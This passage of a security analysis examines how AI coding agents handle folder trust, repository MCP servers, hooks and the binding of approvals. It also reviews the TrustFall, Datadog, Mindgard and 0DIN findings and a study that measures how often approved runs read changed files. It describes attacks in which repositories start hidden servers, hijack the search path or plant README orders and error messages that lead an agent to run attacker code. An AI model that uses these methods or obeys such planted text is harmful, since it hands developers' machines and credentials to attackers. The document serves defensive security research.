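We have less information about the other two. loganrosen (2026), in a proposed addition to GitHub's documentation, confirms that Copilot CLI reads MCP servers from two files in the repository and waits for folder trust before using them. Adversa AI is the table's only source for Cursor's command-line agent. Help Net Security's *One keypress is all it takes to compromise four AI coding tools* quotes Alex Polyakov, Adversa AI's chief technology officer, as saying that Cursor and Copilot showed the same behaviour with different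 approval messages.

An agent may also rely on a trust decision the user made in another program. When Gemini CLI is connected to a code editor, it first checks whether the user trusts the folder in the editor, and that decision overrides Gemini CLI's own records. This saves the user a prompt, but approval meant for the editor's features then also applies to the agent's MCP servers.

### What TrustFall found in Claude Code

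Rony Utevsky, who led the study, examined Claude Code 2.1.129 most closely. The test repository needed only two small settings files, one declaring a local MCP server and the other approving it. After Utevsky accepted the trust prompt, Claude Code read both files and started the server with the user's full permissions. The server started before the model had done anything, and nothing on the screen showed that it was running.

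This was close to the flaw that Check Point had reported in September 2025. Anthropic's fix delayed the repository's server approvals until the user said "yes", but it did not stop the repository from approving servers.

The trust prompt had also become less specific. Before version 2.1, it warned that the project's MCP file could execute code, and it let the user trust the folder with MCP turned off. The later prompt begins "Quick safety check" and says Claude Code will be able to "read, edit, and execute files here". It doesn't mention MCP or offer the option to disable it. Adversa AI objects particularly to the word "here", since an MCP server can read files anywhere the user can, including passwords and other projects.

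Adversa AI's other main finding was that Claude Code let a repository's project files change the settings that approve MCP servers, although Anthropic had already barred those files from changing several other sensitive settings. The table shows four example settings, updated from Anthropic's documentation.

| What a project file tries to do | Treatment in May 2026 | Treatment in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
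| Change the rules of the auto-mode classifier | Ignored | Ignored |
| Start in the mode that skips permission prompts | Accepted after a second warning in red, with "No, exit" preselected | Ignored |
| Approve the project's own MCP servers | Accepted once the user trusts the folder | Accepted once the user trusts the folder |
| Let the model use certain tools without asking | Accepted once the user trusts the folder | Accepted once the user trusts the folder |

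In May, skipping permission prompts produced a second warning, but starting a local MCP server did not. Adversa AI argues that this is the wrong way round. Both can reach everything the user can. Skipping prompts is dangerous, but the model still has to request each command and may refuse a suspicious one. A local MCP server starts without a request from the model, so the model has no chance to refuse.

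The comparison is fair for these two settings but less so for the classifier rules. Adversa AI describes these rules as automatically approving Claude Code's built-in tools. According to Anthropic's settings reference, they adjust what the classifier blocks and allows, so it still reviews the actions they cover. This makes the contrast sharper, because Claude Code did not let a repository change the classifier's rules but did let it start a program that the classifier never reviews.

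Claude Code has become stricter since May. It refuses to let a project file turn off permission prompts, and since version 2.1.207 it waits for the user to trust a folder before acting on server approvals in the project's `.claude/settings.local.json`. Earlier versions could act on those approvals before the user had trusted the folder, as long as Git wasn't tracking the file.

The central finding still appears to hold, though. Anthropic's documentation from November 2026 says "A cloned repository can't approve its own servers", but the explanation that follows applies only to folders the user hasn't trusted. It implies that approvals in the shared project file count once the user accepts the prompt, which is the situation Utevsky tested.

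Administrators can close this gap for their own staff with a managed setting, which overrides anything in the repository and can allow only certain MCP servers or none at all. Polyakov told Help Net Security that Adversa AI rarely sees organisations do this, though that is an impression from one company's work. The option doesn't protect someone who has installed the program and kept its defaults.

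### What Datadog found in August

Codex separates trust in a folder from trust in its hooks. OpenAI added this separation in stages, according to Datadog Security Labs. Version 0.122.0 stopped loading hooks from untrusted projects. Version 0.129.0 skipped each new or changed hook until the user had reviewed its definition, and version 0.131.0 presented these reviews when Codex started. The review covers the command in the settings file but not the contents of any script that command calls.

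Adversa AI wanted this kind of second approval for MCP servers. But in Datadog Security Labs' test, Codex started a project's local MCP server on folder trust alone. Like a hook, the server was a command chosen by the repository, and it had its own arguments and environment settings. It could start before the user had finished reviewing the hooks.

OpenAI made a distinction similar to Anthropic's. In May 2026, OpenAI's *Advanced Configuration* listed settings that Codex ignored in project files because they could redirect the user's credentials or run a command on the machine. One of them was `notify`, which names a program that Codex runs to send notifications. MCP servers weren't on the list, so a repository could still make Codex run a program by declaring a local server.

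Datadog Security Labs' result also undermines an argument that Codex had avoided the TrustFall problem. Vaughan pointed out in *The TrustFall Vulnerability* in May that Codex was missing from Adversa AI's list of affected agents, but Adversa AI had tested only four agents, not including Codex. Vaughan also noted that Codex had no setting to approve every project server at once, but Codex didn't need one because it didn't require separate approval for those servers.

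Vaughan's stronger point was that Codex runs commands in a sandbox. But Vaughan describes the sandbox as covering commands that go through the agent's loop, whereas Codex starts an MCP server itself rather than through that loop. The sandbox might still have limited Datadog Security Labs' test server, because Datadog did not report how much of the machine the server could reach. In the separate GitSpawn flaw, a program that Codex started through Git ran outside the sandbox.

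For Claude Code, the researchers changed the search path so that the agent's startup call to Git ran a file from the repository. They did this without a hook or an MCP server. The file recorded that it had run and then passed the request to the real Git, so Claude Code continued normally and the user had no reason to suspect anything.

Claude Code allows trusted projects to change the search path, and in this test its own startup check used the changed path. The test did not involve a flaw in Git or any forbidden setting.

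Anthropic has since restricted part of this. According to its changelog, since 9 November 2026 Claude Code on Windows has ignored relative entries in the search path when looking for programs it starts itself, such as Git. A relative entry specifies a folder by its position from the current folder, so it works wherever the victim has saved the project. Datadog Security Labs used such an entry, but its example also included a folder normally found on Macs, and the changelog entry covers only Windows.

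### Is accepting the prompt informed consent?

Anthropic reviewed the TrustFall report and declined to treat its findings as a vulnerability. Anthropic did not answer Help Net Security's request for comment, so its position is known mainly through Adversa AI. According to Adversa AI, Anthropic regards accepting the trust prompt as consent to the whole project configuration, including its MCP servers. On this view, a server breaches the trust boundary only if it starts before the user answers the prompt, as in Check Point's case.

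Adversa AI accepts that Anthropic may put the boundary there, but objects that users aren't told what they are agreeing to. It argues that a reasonable person would take "trust this folder" to mean the code inside the folder, and wouldn't expect a program to start immediately with access to files outside it.

Anthropic has good reasons for its position. Visual Studio Code's developers had already tried a separate prompt for each feature, and they gave up because the prompts multiplied without covering everything. A single question is easier to understand, and the answer depends on information the user may have and the program lacks, namely where the project came from. Most people who trust a project will soon run its tests or install its packages anyway, which gives the project's authors much the same access.

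That last argument is weaker for people who open a project only to read it or to ask an agent what it does, since they may not plan to run the code. Visual Studio Code lets them read it in Restricted Mode, and Gemini CLI lets them use the agent with the project's settings turned off. The old Claude Code prompt offered a middle option that turned off only MCP.

Anthropic's own design also fits poorly with the idea that trusting a folder covers everything in it, because Claude Code has a second prompt for project MCP servers. Anthropic describes its extra protection for some settings as defence in depth, meaning a further layer behind the main boundary. That is a reasonable case for more than one layer, but a second prompt does little against a hostile repository if the repository's own files can answer it. The prompt still lets a user decline an unwanted server in a legitimate project.

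Anthropic published a security advisory in 2025 about an unclear trust prompt, so it has accepted that the wording matters. The current text mentions executing files, but not that a program may start immediately or that it can act outside the folder. Adversa AI is right that this falls short of informed consent.

It is harder to know how much a better prompt would help. Adversa AI offers no user study showing that people misunderstand the current one, or that they answer differently when they see a list of servers. It writes that developers click through such prompts dozens of times a week. If so, many wouldn't read a longer prompt either. The victims of the fake job interviews accepted Visual Studio Code's prompt about trusting the authors because they believed they knew who the authors were.

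Even a careful reader can miss something harmful in a list. An attacker can give a server an ordinary name, such as "linter", and a command that runs a script doesn't show what the script contains. The program also has to read the project's files to produce the list, before the user has agreed to anything. Crosley's rule that no project file should affect the trust decision would forbid this, but Gemini CLI's scan seems a sensible exception as long as the program only displays what it finds.

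Preselecting "no" might do more than adding text, because someone who presses Enter without reading would then refuse. Adversa AI recommends this for a separate MCP prompt. It also wants Claude Code to ignore server approvals in project files, so that developers would put them in their personal settings instead. A personal setting that approves every project's servers would also approve those in a stranger's project, so Adversa AI adds that each new server should still need its own approval.

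### Why a list of dangerous settings stays incomplete

Adversa AI says Anthropic should next bar three settings from project files: the two that approve MCP servers and the one that lets the model use tools without asking. This would have stopped the attack Utevsky tested, but not the one Datadog Security Labs tested three months later, which changed the search path. It also would not stop a hook that runs when a session begins, the method the Miasma worm used.

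Environment settings show why adding more names doesn't solve the problem. The search path affects any program that calls another by name. `BASH_ENV` takes effect only when a Bash shell starts, and `NODE_OPTIONS` and `PYTHONPATH` take effect only when Node.js and Python start. As Datadog Security Labs points out, any program can treat an environment variable as an instruction to run code. The agent's developers would have to know every such variable in every program a user might have installed.

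The agent's own features give a repository more ways to run commands. A remote MCP server normally starts nothing on the user's machine, but Anthropic's documentation describes a `headersHelper` option that names a local command to produce the server's login details. A reviewer who checked only for local servers would miss this command. Claude Code withholds some credentials from the command when it comes from a repository.

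Claude Code uses a similar list to stop a project from sending the user's credentials to a remote server. If the project's file refers to `ANTHROPIC_API_KEY`, for example, Claude Code substitutes an empty value. A variable called `API_KEY` isn't on the list, so Claude Code still sends its value. Blocking every variable that might hold a secret would break servers that need one.

Anthropic's changelog shows that this work continues. On 30 October 2026, the `/ultrareview` command began checking folder trust before calling Git. A week later, Claude Code stopped project files from turning one of auto mode's checks back on after the user had switched it off elsewhere. Each change closes one particular route, which someone had to notice first.

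An agent can avoid some of this by deciding which settings a repository may change and ignoring the rest. Visual Studio Code treats add-ons this way. In Restricted Mode, it disables any add-on whose author hasn't declared that it can run there, so a new one stays off until somebody has considered the risk. But for the editor's own settings, Microsoft describes a set that Restricted Mode disables, so its developers have to remember to add each new dangerous setting.

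Some settings also let a repository add restrictions but not remove the user's. For example, Claude Code has a setting that stops the model's file tools from reading outside the project. According to Anthropic, a repository can turn this setting on but can't turn it off if the user has turned it on. A team can therefore share a stricter rule without a stranger's project being able to use the setting to weaken the user's protection.

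## What changes when a program keeps running instead of installing once?

npm installs a project's packages and exits. A coding agent may stay open all day and return to the same project for years, and one "yes" to the trust prompt can cover scripts that nobody had written when the user answered. By the time one of those scripts runs, the project's settings may have changed, the user may have signed in to more services, and the model may have rewritten some of the files involved.

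### New settings under an old approval

According to Anthropic, Claude Code monitors its settings files while it runs and applies most changes without a restart, including changes to hooks, permissions and credential helpers. It also loads settings from a project's `.claude` folder if the folder is added during the session. Suppose a developer has the web project open in Claude Code and downloads a colleague's latest commits in another window. If those commits add a formatting hook, the hook can run after the model's next edit. A new default model doesn't take effect until the next session, because Claude Code reads that setting only at startup.

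Reloading lets security fixes reach sessions that are already running. If a team finds and deletes a hostile hook, the deletion takes effect as soon as the developer updates the project, and so does a new rule that blocks a dangerous command. Anthropic's *Automate actions with hooks* explains how to write a hook that runs when a settings file changes and can stop the new version from taking effect. The user has to set this up, so it doesn't protect anyone by default.

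An agent may not ask for approval again after a restart, either. Mindgard's *Approve Once, Exploit Forever* describes a user who trusts a project with harmless settings, downloads a later commit that changes the command for an MCP server, and reopens the agent. It reports that, as of February 2026, Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI all ran the new command without asking again. Codex has since started asking about changed hooks, but not about local MCP servers.

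The people who can change the settings also change over time. In Mindgard's example, a contractor joins a project in July, and their commits run under trust that the user granted in January. Someone who steals a collaborator's access token can exploit that earlier trust too. In npm 12, an approval for an exact version lapses when the package's author publishes a new one, but folder trust normally continues no matter who writes the next commit.

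### Frequent runs and later credentials

Anthropic's *Hooks reference* groups Claude Code's main events into those that happen once per session, once per turn (a user message and the work that follows it), or every time the model uses a tool. Even a session-start hook can run several times in one sitting, because it also runs when the user clears the conversation and when Claude Code condenses a long one into a summary. If the model hands part of a task to a subagent, a helper with its own tool calls, the project's hooks run there too. Claude Code has an option to remove a hook after its first successful run, but the option works only for hooks that come with a skill, not for those in settings files.

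The script receives new information each time it runs. Claude Code passes a hook the details of the event and the location of a file containing the conversation so far. The web project's formatting script receives the name of the edited file, but it could also read everything the user and the model have written, including a password the user pasted in by mistake. The script also inherits most of Claude Code's environment variables, which often include access keys.

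An install script can read only what is on the machine while it runs, but a hook keeps running, so it can also read credentials added after the user accepted it. Suppose a user accepts a hook on Monday that runs on every edit. On Thursday, the user signs in to a cloud service, and its command-line tool saves a token in the home folder. The next edit runs the hook, which can read the token. If the user sets a key in a terminal window, hooks can read it the next time the user starts the agent from that window.

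Apache Magpie's *Secure agent setup*, guidance from an open-source project, describes a wrapper that removes environment variables that look like credentials, such as those for Amazon's cloud and GitHub, before starting Claude Code. Otherwise, commands started by the agent would inherit them. Claude Code also has an optional setting that strips some variables from the processes it starts. Neither measure hides a token saved in a file, and doing that requires a sandbox.

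### Repetition and change are different risks

If the model makes 50 edits a day in the web project, the formatting hook runs 10,000 times over 200 working days. If the script and everything it loads stay the same, the last run is no more likely to be malicious than the first. The harmless runs are evidence that the script is safe, but only slight evidence, because malware can be written to act later.

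The harm a hostile script could do grows the more often it runs. Over a year, it gets access to more credentials, conversations and code, and more chances to alter that code. A formatter is supposed to rewrite files after the model has finished with them, so if a hostile one added a line to a new login page, the change might look like part of its normal work.

Repeated runs matter less if the attacker needs only one. A script with the user's full permissions can install a program that stays on the machine and collects later credentials without the script running again, as the backdoor in the axios attack could. Repeated runs are more useful to an attacker when the script can't leave anything behind, for example because the machine is reset after each session, or when a new background program would attract attention.

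Any change to the script, the style rules, the formatter's add-ons or the hook itself brings a new risk, because someone may have made the new version hostile. A simple calculation shows how these risks add up.

Let q be the chance that any one accepted change is hostile, and let n be the number of accepted changes, including the version the user first accepted. If the changes are independent, the chance that all n are harmless is (1 - q)^n, so the chance that at least one is hostile is 1 - (1 - q)^n. The table uses q = 1 in 10,000, and all its numbers are illustrative.

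| Case | Runs | Accepted changes (n) | Chance that at least one is hostile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged script, first day | 50 | 1 | 0.01% |
| Unchanged script, one year | 10,000 | 1 | 0.01% |
| Six changes | 10,000 | 6 | 0.06% |
| Fifty changes | 10,000 | 50 | 0.5% |
| Five hundred changes | 10,000 | 500 | 4.9% |

The number of runs does not affect the last column. For small values, the result is close to n times q. With 500 changes, this multiplication gives 5 percent, which is slightly too high because it counts a history with two hostile changes twice.

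Independence means that one hostile change doesn't make another more or less likely. Real attacks aren't independent. In the keyv attack, for example, one hostile change followed another within minutes. If hostile changes come in bursts but still make up 1 in 10,000 overall, they affect fewer projects, so the formula overstates a typical project's chance of getting one.

The risk also varies because q differs between projects and over time. q is probably very low for two colleagues who have shared a private project for years, and higher for a popular library with dozens of contributors whose accounts are worth stealing. If someone steals a token, q can rise suddenly without the user knowing. Review lowers q, but Mindgard points out that a reviewer can easily miss one changed word in a settings file when the pull request covers forty files.

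The right value of n is uncertain too. According to Mindgard, hook and MCP settings rarely change once a project is set up and may stay the same for months. If n counts only changes to those settings, a developer might accept six a year, not 500. Each change also deserves more suspicion than an ordinary commit, because there are few routine reasons to edit these settings.

A count of settings changes leaves out much of what the hook runs. In Anthropic's example, the hook starts Prettier through `npx`, so the hook's text can stay the same while the project moves to a new version of Prettier. Someone who counts changes to scripts, add-ons and packages across twenty projects could reach 500 fairly quickly. But someone who updates once a week may never download a hostile commit that the maintainers removed within hours, so that commit wouldn't count as an accepted change.

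### Files that the agent writes and then runs

A package manager mostly runs code that other people wrote, but a coding agent also writes code, some of which may run moments later.

In the web project, the user might ask the model to make the formatting script handle a new file type. The model's edit to the script triggers the formatting hook, so the new version runs immediately with the user's full permissions. If Claude Code requires approval for edits, the user can inspect this one first but isn't asked separately before the script runs. If the user has already accepted all edits for the session, the edit and the run both happen without a prompt.

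Anthropic gives a more common example, a hook that runs the project's tests in the background whenever the model writes a JavaScript or TypeScript file. This is useful because the model soon learns whether its change broke something. In manual mode, though, the model would normally need approval to run `npm test` itself. With the hook in place, it can write a new test and the agent program will run it without that approval. **Permission to edit files becomes, in practice, permission to run code.**

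According to Anthropic, Claude Code never automatically approves the model's writes to certain paths, including `.git` and `.claude`, unless the session can bypass permission prompts. In an ordinary session, the model therefore can't add a hook to the project's settings without approval. A formatting script stored in `.claude` would get the same protection, but the project's source code and tests can't, because the model has to edit them to do its job.

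A team can also forbid edits to a particular script. According to Anthropic, such a rule covers the model's file tools and the shell commands that Claude Code recognises as changing files, but not a Python or Node program that opens the file itself. The model could therefore still run a build program that rewrites the formatting script, unless a sandbox prevents it.

Saved approvals have a similar gap. When a user allows `npm test` and chooses not to be asked again, Claude Code saves a rule for future sessions anywhere in that repository, including its worktrees. The rule still matches after the model or a colleague changes what the tests do, so an approval given in March can cover code written in October.

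Any of this can cause harm even if the model has no bad intentions. It might make a mistake in a script that deletes temporary files, or follow an instruction that an attacker hid in a bug report. In all of the 2026 attacks on hooks described earlier, the attackers or their malware planted the hostile files directly, without relying on the model to write them. The risk follows from how these agents work, but how often it leads to harm is unknown.

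### Commands that the agent runs to fix an error

A model may also run a project's script because doing so looks like the next step in its task. In *Clone This Repo and I Own Your Machine*, Hall and Engelbrecht (2026) demonstrated this for 0DIN, Mozilla's bug-bounty programme for AI systems. They prepared a repository whose files contained no attack code and asked Claude Code to get the project running.

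Claude Code read the setup notes, installed the requirements and tried to use the program. The program stopped with an error that gave the command for a required setup step, and Claude Code ran it. The setup script then fetched a value from a record that the researchers controlled outside the repository, and executed it. This gave them remote control of the machine with the developer's permissions, while the terminal showed only that setup had started and that the environment was ready.

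The claim that the repository held no malicious code is true only in the narrow sense that the attack code was elsewhere. The repository did contain a script that would run whatever was in an outside record. A careful reader could have objected to that line, and a security scanner could look for it, so Hall and Engelbrecht go too far when they write that no scanner would ever catch the attack. Their stronger point is that an attacker could later change what the script does without making a commit. AllanOricil raised the same problem about install scripts that download programs.

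The demonstration shows that the attack is possible but gives no success rate. SecurityWeek describes the same events and doesn't report a separate test. A person following the setup notes might well have run the command too, but an installer would have stopped at the error and left that person to decide what to do. Claude Code instead treated fixing the error as part of its task.

The same habit could weaken a default-deny installer. When npm 12 skips the script that compiles canvas, a program that uses canvas may later fail because the compiled code is missing. An agent asked to fix that failure could reasonably find npm's approval command, approve the script and rebuild the package. This would solve the user's problem, but nobody would have reviewed the script unless the agent program asked first.

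In *Workspace Topology as an Attack Vector in Agentic Coding Assistants*, Day, Yadlapalli and colleagues (2026) tested a cruder version of this attack, in which text in the project orders the model to run a script. They planted a harmless script in 100 open-source repositories and put the order at the start of each project's README file. They then asked the agent, OpenCode with the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, to explain the code, a task that doesn't require running anything.

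The researchers scored each repository on modularity, or how well its code was divided into separate parts. The agent ran the script in 44 percent of sessions in the least modular repositories and 26.5 percent in the most modular. It opened the README at least 86 percent of the time in every group, so most of the difference came from how often it then ran the script. The repositories also differed in other ways, so modularity may not be the cause.

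These rates are weak evidence about the agents most people use, because Day and colleagues tested one model from 2025 in a setup that let it run commands without asking. The results also depended heavily on wording and placement. In a separate test with a plain one-line order, the model obeyed in 8 percent or fewer of the sessions in which it read the file. A stronger model may refuse such a blunt order more often, but the 0DIN repository used an ordinary error message that gave Claude Code little reason to be suspicious.

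When the researchers added a written policy against running scripts found in the repository, the rate fell from 25.7 to 10.2 percent. They put the policy in the repository's own instruction file, and a hostile author would leave it out. The policy would be more useful in a legitimate project where an attacker had altered only the documentation.

### Installers don't run only once either

Package managers also run repeatedly, so their contrast with coding agents is weaker than it first appears. Build servers often reinstall a project's packages for every build, and developers reinstall them after many updates. An agent can make installs even more frequent. An older version of Anthropic's documentation suggests installing dependencies with a session-start hook, which would run the package manager at the start of every session.

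Package updates also count as accepted changes in the formula. A project with dozens of dependencies could accept 500 new package versions long before its hooks had changed 500 times. The risk from accumulated changes therefore applies to packages as well as hooks, and may often be greater for packages.

Installed packages also keep running. A web server's packages run for as long as the server does and can read credentials that arrive long after installation. Prettier, also an installed package, runs just as often whether a hook or the developer's editor starts it after each edit. If running often were enough to justify blocking a hook, it would also justify blocking most of the software a developer uses.

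Lockfiles and exact-version approvals give package managers a record of what has changed. Most agents keep no comparable record for the script that a hook runs. The record mainly helps against hostile package authors, because a collaborator can change the lockfile and the list of approvals in one commit.

The clearest difference is that a coding agent, unlike npm, has a model that can rewrite a project's tests, or read an error message and look for another command to try. Blocking repository hooks would stop an edited script from running automatically after the edit, but it would not have stopped the 0DIN attack, because the model requested that command itself.

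## What should an approval be tied to?

When a user approves a hook, the agent program has to store something that identifies the hook next time, such as the folder's path, the hook's name or a digest of its files. This choice, the approval's binding, determines which later changes need new approval and which run under the existing one.

### The gap between checking and running

Programmers call this problem "time of check to time of use". A program checks something and acts on it later without detecting that it changed in between. The gap lasts a fraction of a second in most software, which gives an attacker little time, but it can last for years in a coding agent. Mindgard describes the check as the user's answer to the trust prompt and the use as the agent starting a command, so the gap includes every session after the first.

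An attacker can exploit this without forging an approval. Hossen (2026) points out in *When the Approved File Is Unchanged* that an ordinary contributor's write access is enough. The attacker changes a file other than the approved one, which the same run also reads. The stored approval is still genuine, and the approved file may be exactly as the user saw it.

Checking again at the start of each session would narrow the gap but not close it. If the model edited the web project's formatting script halfway through a session, the next hook would run a version that the agent program had never compared with the approved one. The program has to check just before each run and run the same content it checked. Hossen suggests running from a verified snapshot, so that nobody can change a file after the check.

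### Three closed reports

Within two weeks in February 2026, Mindgard reported to Anthropic, OpenAI and Google that their agents ran MCP server commands that had changed since the user trusted the folder. Mindgard also found nine more ways to exploit this gap in Claude Code. Some ran commands, while others leaked data or planted instructions for the model. Codex already calculated a fingerprint of the project's settings but didn't cancel the trust when the fingerprint changed.

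None of the three companies disputed the behaviour, and all closed the reports without treating it as a vulnerability. Google classed it as intended. Anthropic said that a user who trusts a folder also trusts the repository's contents as they change, and that developers should catch bad changes through pull requests and code review. OpenAI also regarded the repository as already trusted. It added that asking after every change could cause approval fatigue, in which people see so many prompts that they stop reading them. The prompts would also overlap if several developer tools each asked about the same change.

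Mindgard replied that trust prompts don't show users that they are accepting every future commit. It said code reviewers may not know that a particular field in a settings file starts a process. It agreed that overlapping prompts are a problem the companies should coordinate on, but said they weren't a reason to leave out the check. On prompt fatigue, it expected most users to see no prompts in an ordinary week, because these settings rarely change.

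Anthropic's argument is strongest in a company where a second person must approve every change. It doesn't hold when an attacker can push directly with a stolen account, as in the Miasma attack on `durabletask`, because nobody reviews the commit before colleagues download it. Even a reviewer is deciding whether a change suits the project, and may give little thought to what it will do on a colleague's laptop.

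The fatigue argument is harder to dismiss. Mindgard gives no count of how often settings change, and its proposed fix covers more than settings. The agent would store digests of the settings files and every file they refer to, including hook scripts. If any digest differed at the next session, the agent would show the user what had changed and who had committed it, then ask for approval again. A script can change while the hook's entry in the settings stays the same, so a fix that closes the gap would ask more often than the argument that settings rarely change suggests.

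### Asking again when the definition changes

Mindgard pointed to Cursor and Visual Studio Code to show that renewed approval was practical. Cursor is still a good example, but Visual Studio Code no longer is.

Cursor used to store MCP approvals under the server's name. Charikov, Zaikin and Vanunu (2025) showed in *CVE-2025-54136* that once a user had approved a harmless server, anyone who could edit the project's file could change the server's command, and Cursor would run the new command whenever the project opened. According to MITRE (2025), the flaw affected versions up to 1.2.4, and the attacker needed either write access to a branch the victim was using or a way to change files on the victim's machine.

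The researchers reported the flaw on 16 July 2025, and Cursor released a fix in version 1.3 on 29 July. Cursor now prompts the user again after any change to a server's configuration, even an added space, as Charikov and colleagues confirmed by testing. Some of these prompts will be unnecessary, since an added space doesn't affect what runs. But if Cursor judged which edits were harmless, an attacker could look for mistakes in that judgement.

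Visual Studio Code had a similar rule in June 2026. Its documentation said users would have to confirm their trust in a server again after changing its configuration, unless they started it directly from the settings file. By late November, according to VS Code's *Understand trust and safety for AI agents*, servers declared in a repository inherited the folder's trust, and only servers from other sources could prompt again after a change. The *MCP configuration reference* adds that the command for resetting trust in servers doesn't affect those declared in a repository. Microsoft has moved towards the position that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google took in February. It doesn't explain why, although the same documentation warns that people who approve commands repeatedly may pay less attention to them.

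OpenAI takes the opposite approach, at least for hooks. According to OpenAI's *Hooks*, Codex's separate hook review records trust against a digest of each hook's exact definition, including hooks that arrive in a plugin, an add-on package for the agent. Codex skips unreviewed hooks, which is a drawback when a hook is there for protection. If a team improves a hook that keeps the model away from password files, the hook won't run on a developer's machine until that developer reviews the new version.

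The digest doesn't cover the scripts a hook calls, yet several of OpenAI's examples define a hook as a command that runs a Python script from the repository's `.codex/hooks` folder. Someone can rewrite that script without changing the definition, and Codex will run the new version without another review.

### Six bindings and one edited file

Suppose the user has approved the web project's formatting hook, and a colleague then edits the file of style rules so that the formatter loads a new add-on. The hook's definition and the formatting script haven't changed, but on the next edit the hook will run code the user never approved.

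| Binding | Where it is in use | Does the agent ask again? | What would end the approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Folder path | Folder trust in Claude Code and Gemini CLI | No | Moving the project or withdrawing trust |
| Name | Cursor's MCP approvals before version 1.3 | No | Renaming the server |
| Command's text | Saved command approvals in Claude Code and Codex | No | Wording the command differently |
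| Digest of the definition | Codex hooks | No | Editing the hook's entry in the settings |
| Digest of every file the run reads | Proposed by researchers | Yes | Editing any of those files |
| Commit | Automated jobs fixed to one commit | Yes | Moving to any other commit |

Tying an approval to a path is the loosest of these options. In Visual Studio Code, trust in a parent folder extends to its subfolders, so a user who trusts a general projects folder has already approved any repository they later clone into it.

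Tying approval to a name is a problem for plugins as well as MCP servers. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *A Blind Trust, the Bloody Thrust* that updates to an already trusted plugin could introduce hostile hooks in all seven agent programs they tested, including Codex, despite OpenAI's description of its review.

Tying the approval to a digest of the formatting script would be stricter than tying it to a digest of the definition, but it wouldn't help here because the colleague edited only the rules. OpenClaw, an open-source agent, adopted a similar rule after a flaw disclosed in March 2026. According to Hossen, it refuses to run a script through an interpreter such as Python unless the approval covers exactly one local script file. This is enough for a script that reads nothing else.

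An approval tied to a commit covers the rules file and everything else in the repository. Hossen recommends this binding for any run that can use it. However, even correcting a typo in the documentation creates a new commit and ends the approval. A formatting hook is also difficult to cover, because it tidies a file that the model has just edited and nobody has committed. The agent could take the script and the rules from the approved commit and only the edited file from the working folder, but the developer would then have to approve again after every update or keep using old rules.

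The agent also has to confirm that it received the commit it asked for. *Plugin4Shell* (Constantin, 2026) describes a flaw in four agents, which requested a plugin at a reviewed commit but didn't check what they received. Anthropic and OpenAI had fixed the flaw by 21 September, but Microsoft had not. Google will not fix it in Gemini CLI because it is retiring the program.

### Sound and exact bindings

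An approval can be tied to every file in the repository that a particular run is configured to read, a scope between a single file and a whole commit. Hossen calls these files the authority set. It includes the file presented for approval and all the files reached from it by following references. For the formatting hook, the set contains the settings file, the script, the rules and any add-ons kept in the repository.

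An approval is **sound** if it covers every file the run reads, and **exact** if it covers those files and nothing else. An approval of the formatting script alone is unsound. An approval of a commit is always sound, but it is exact only if the run reads the entire repository, which is unusual.

Soundness protects the user from unapproved changes, and exactness avoids unnecessary prompts. Neither shows whether the files were safe when the user approved them. If the user approved a hostile script, a sound approval will let that script keep running as long as it doesn't change.

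The digest for a set of files takes two steps. The program sorts the files by path and writes a line for each, consisting of the path, a zero byte as a separator, and the digest of the file's contents. It then takes a digest of all the lines together. With SHA-256, a standard method of calculating digests, the calculation for three files is:

```
line(file)  = path + zero byte + SHA-256(contents)
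set digest  = SHA-256(line(file 1) + newline + line(file 2) + newline + line(file 3))
```

Sorting makes the result independent of the order in which the program found the files. Including the paths means that swapping the contents of two files changes the set digest. When the colleague edits the rules, that file's digest changes, so the set digest changes too and the agent asks for approval again.

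This calculation would miss a new file. If the formatter loads everything in an add-ons folder, an attacker could put another add-on there without editing any file on the list. Hossen therefore treats such a folder as a single entry that covers the names and digests of all its files, so adding a file changes the result.

The definition covers only what is in the repository. Hossen leaves downloaded packages and cloud services to other controls, such as lockfiles. If the formatter's add-ons came from npm, the approval could cover the lockfile, but the agent would also need to check that the installed copies matched it. In the 0DIN demonstration, the researchers could replace the command without changing a digest of the repository's files, because the command was in a record outside the repository.

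Applying the definition to hooks also requires deciding what counts as reading. A formatter opens the source file it formats, and if that file were in the set, every edit would end the approval. Hossen kept files that determined what a run would deploy, publish or decide. A similar standard would include the formatter's rules but not the code it formats.

A hook that runs the project's tests also executes the source code the model is there to change. A sound approval would have to cover nearly all of that code, and it would lapse whenever the model edited it. File digests are a reasonable protection for formatters, credential helpers and hooks that guard sensitive files, but for a test hook it makes more sense to limit what the process can access.

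### How often the other files change

Hossen measured the problem in 20 public repositories, each with one file that someone might plausibly approve and an authority set checked by hand. The sets ranged from 2 to 44 files, with a median of 5. Hossen then went back through up to 500 non-merge commits in each repository.

| Commits | Number |
|---|---|
| All commits examined | 5,251 |
| Changed at least one file the run reads | 542 |
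| Changed the approved file | 246 |
| Changed only the other files the run reads | 296 |

Of the commits that changed something the run reads, 54.6 percent left the approved file unchanged, so a check on that file alone would have missed those changes. These commits were ordinary development, not attacks, and they occurred in 15 of the 20 repositories.

The exact percentage is uncertain. One repository supplied 130 of the 296 commits, and without it the share drops to 43.6 percent. When Hossen allowed for the small number of repositories, the 95 percent interval ran from 35.6 to 70.6 percent. Even at the low end, checking only the approved file would miss about a third of the relevant changes.

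Hossen edited local copies of two of the projects to show what such a change could do. In one, an edit to a file that an approved deployment workflow relies on gave a cloud role permission to write to a storage area. In the other, changing one number in a configuration file lowered the human approvals required for high-risk changes from one to zero. Both edits passed a check on the approved file but failed a check on the full set.

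None of the 20 cases is an agent hook. Most are workflows, which are files that tell an automation service how to build, release or deploy a project. Hossen also searched specifically for files that rely on other files, so the study can't show how many hooks do this or how often the files they depend on change. It does show that a team can leave the approved file unchanged for a long time while changing what happens when it runs.

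It also quantifies the fatigue argument. An approval tied to the full set would have needed renewal on 542 of the 5,251 commits, about one in ten. At that rate, a project with 50 commits a week would have about five that required a new approval. A developer who updated once a week would see one prompt for all of them, while one who updated after every commit would see about five. The rate varied by type of project, from about 2 percent of commits for policy files to 47 percent for reusable workflow steps.

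If hooks resemble these workflows, that is far more often than Mindgard expected. All 296 extra requests would have concerned legitimate work, so a user could have approved each one unread without harm, and would have got used to doing so. But a check on the approved file alone leaves out these requests, so an agent can't drop them without reopening the gap. It can make each one quicker to judge by showing only the changed lines, as Mindgard proposes, instead of asking about the whole project again.

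### Naming the files is harder than hashing them

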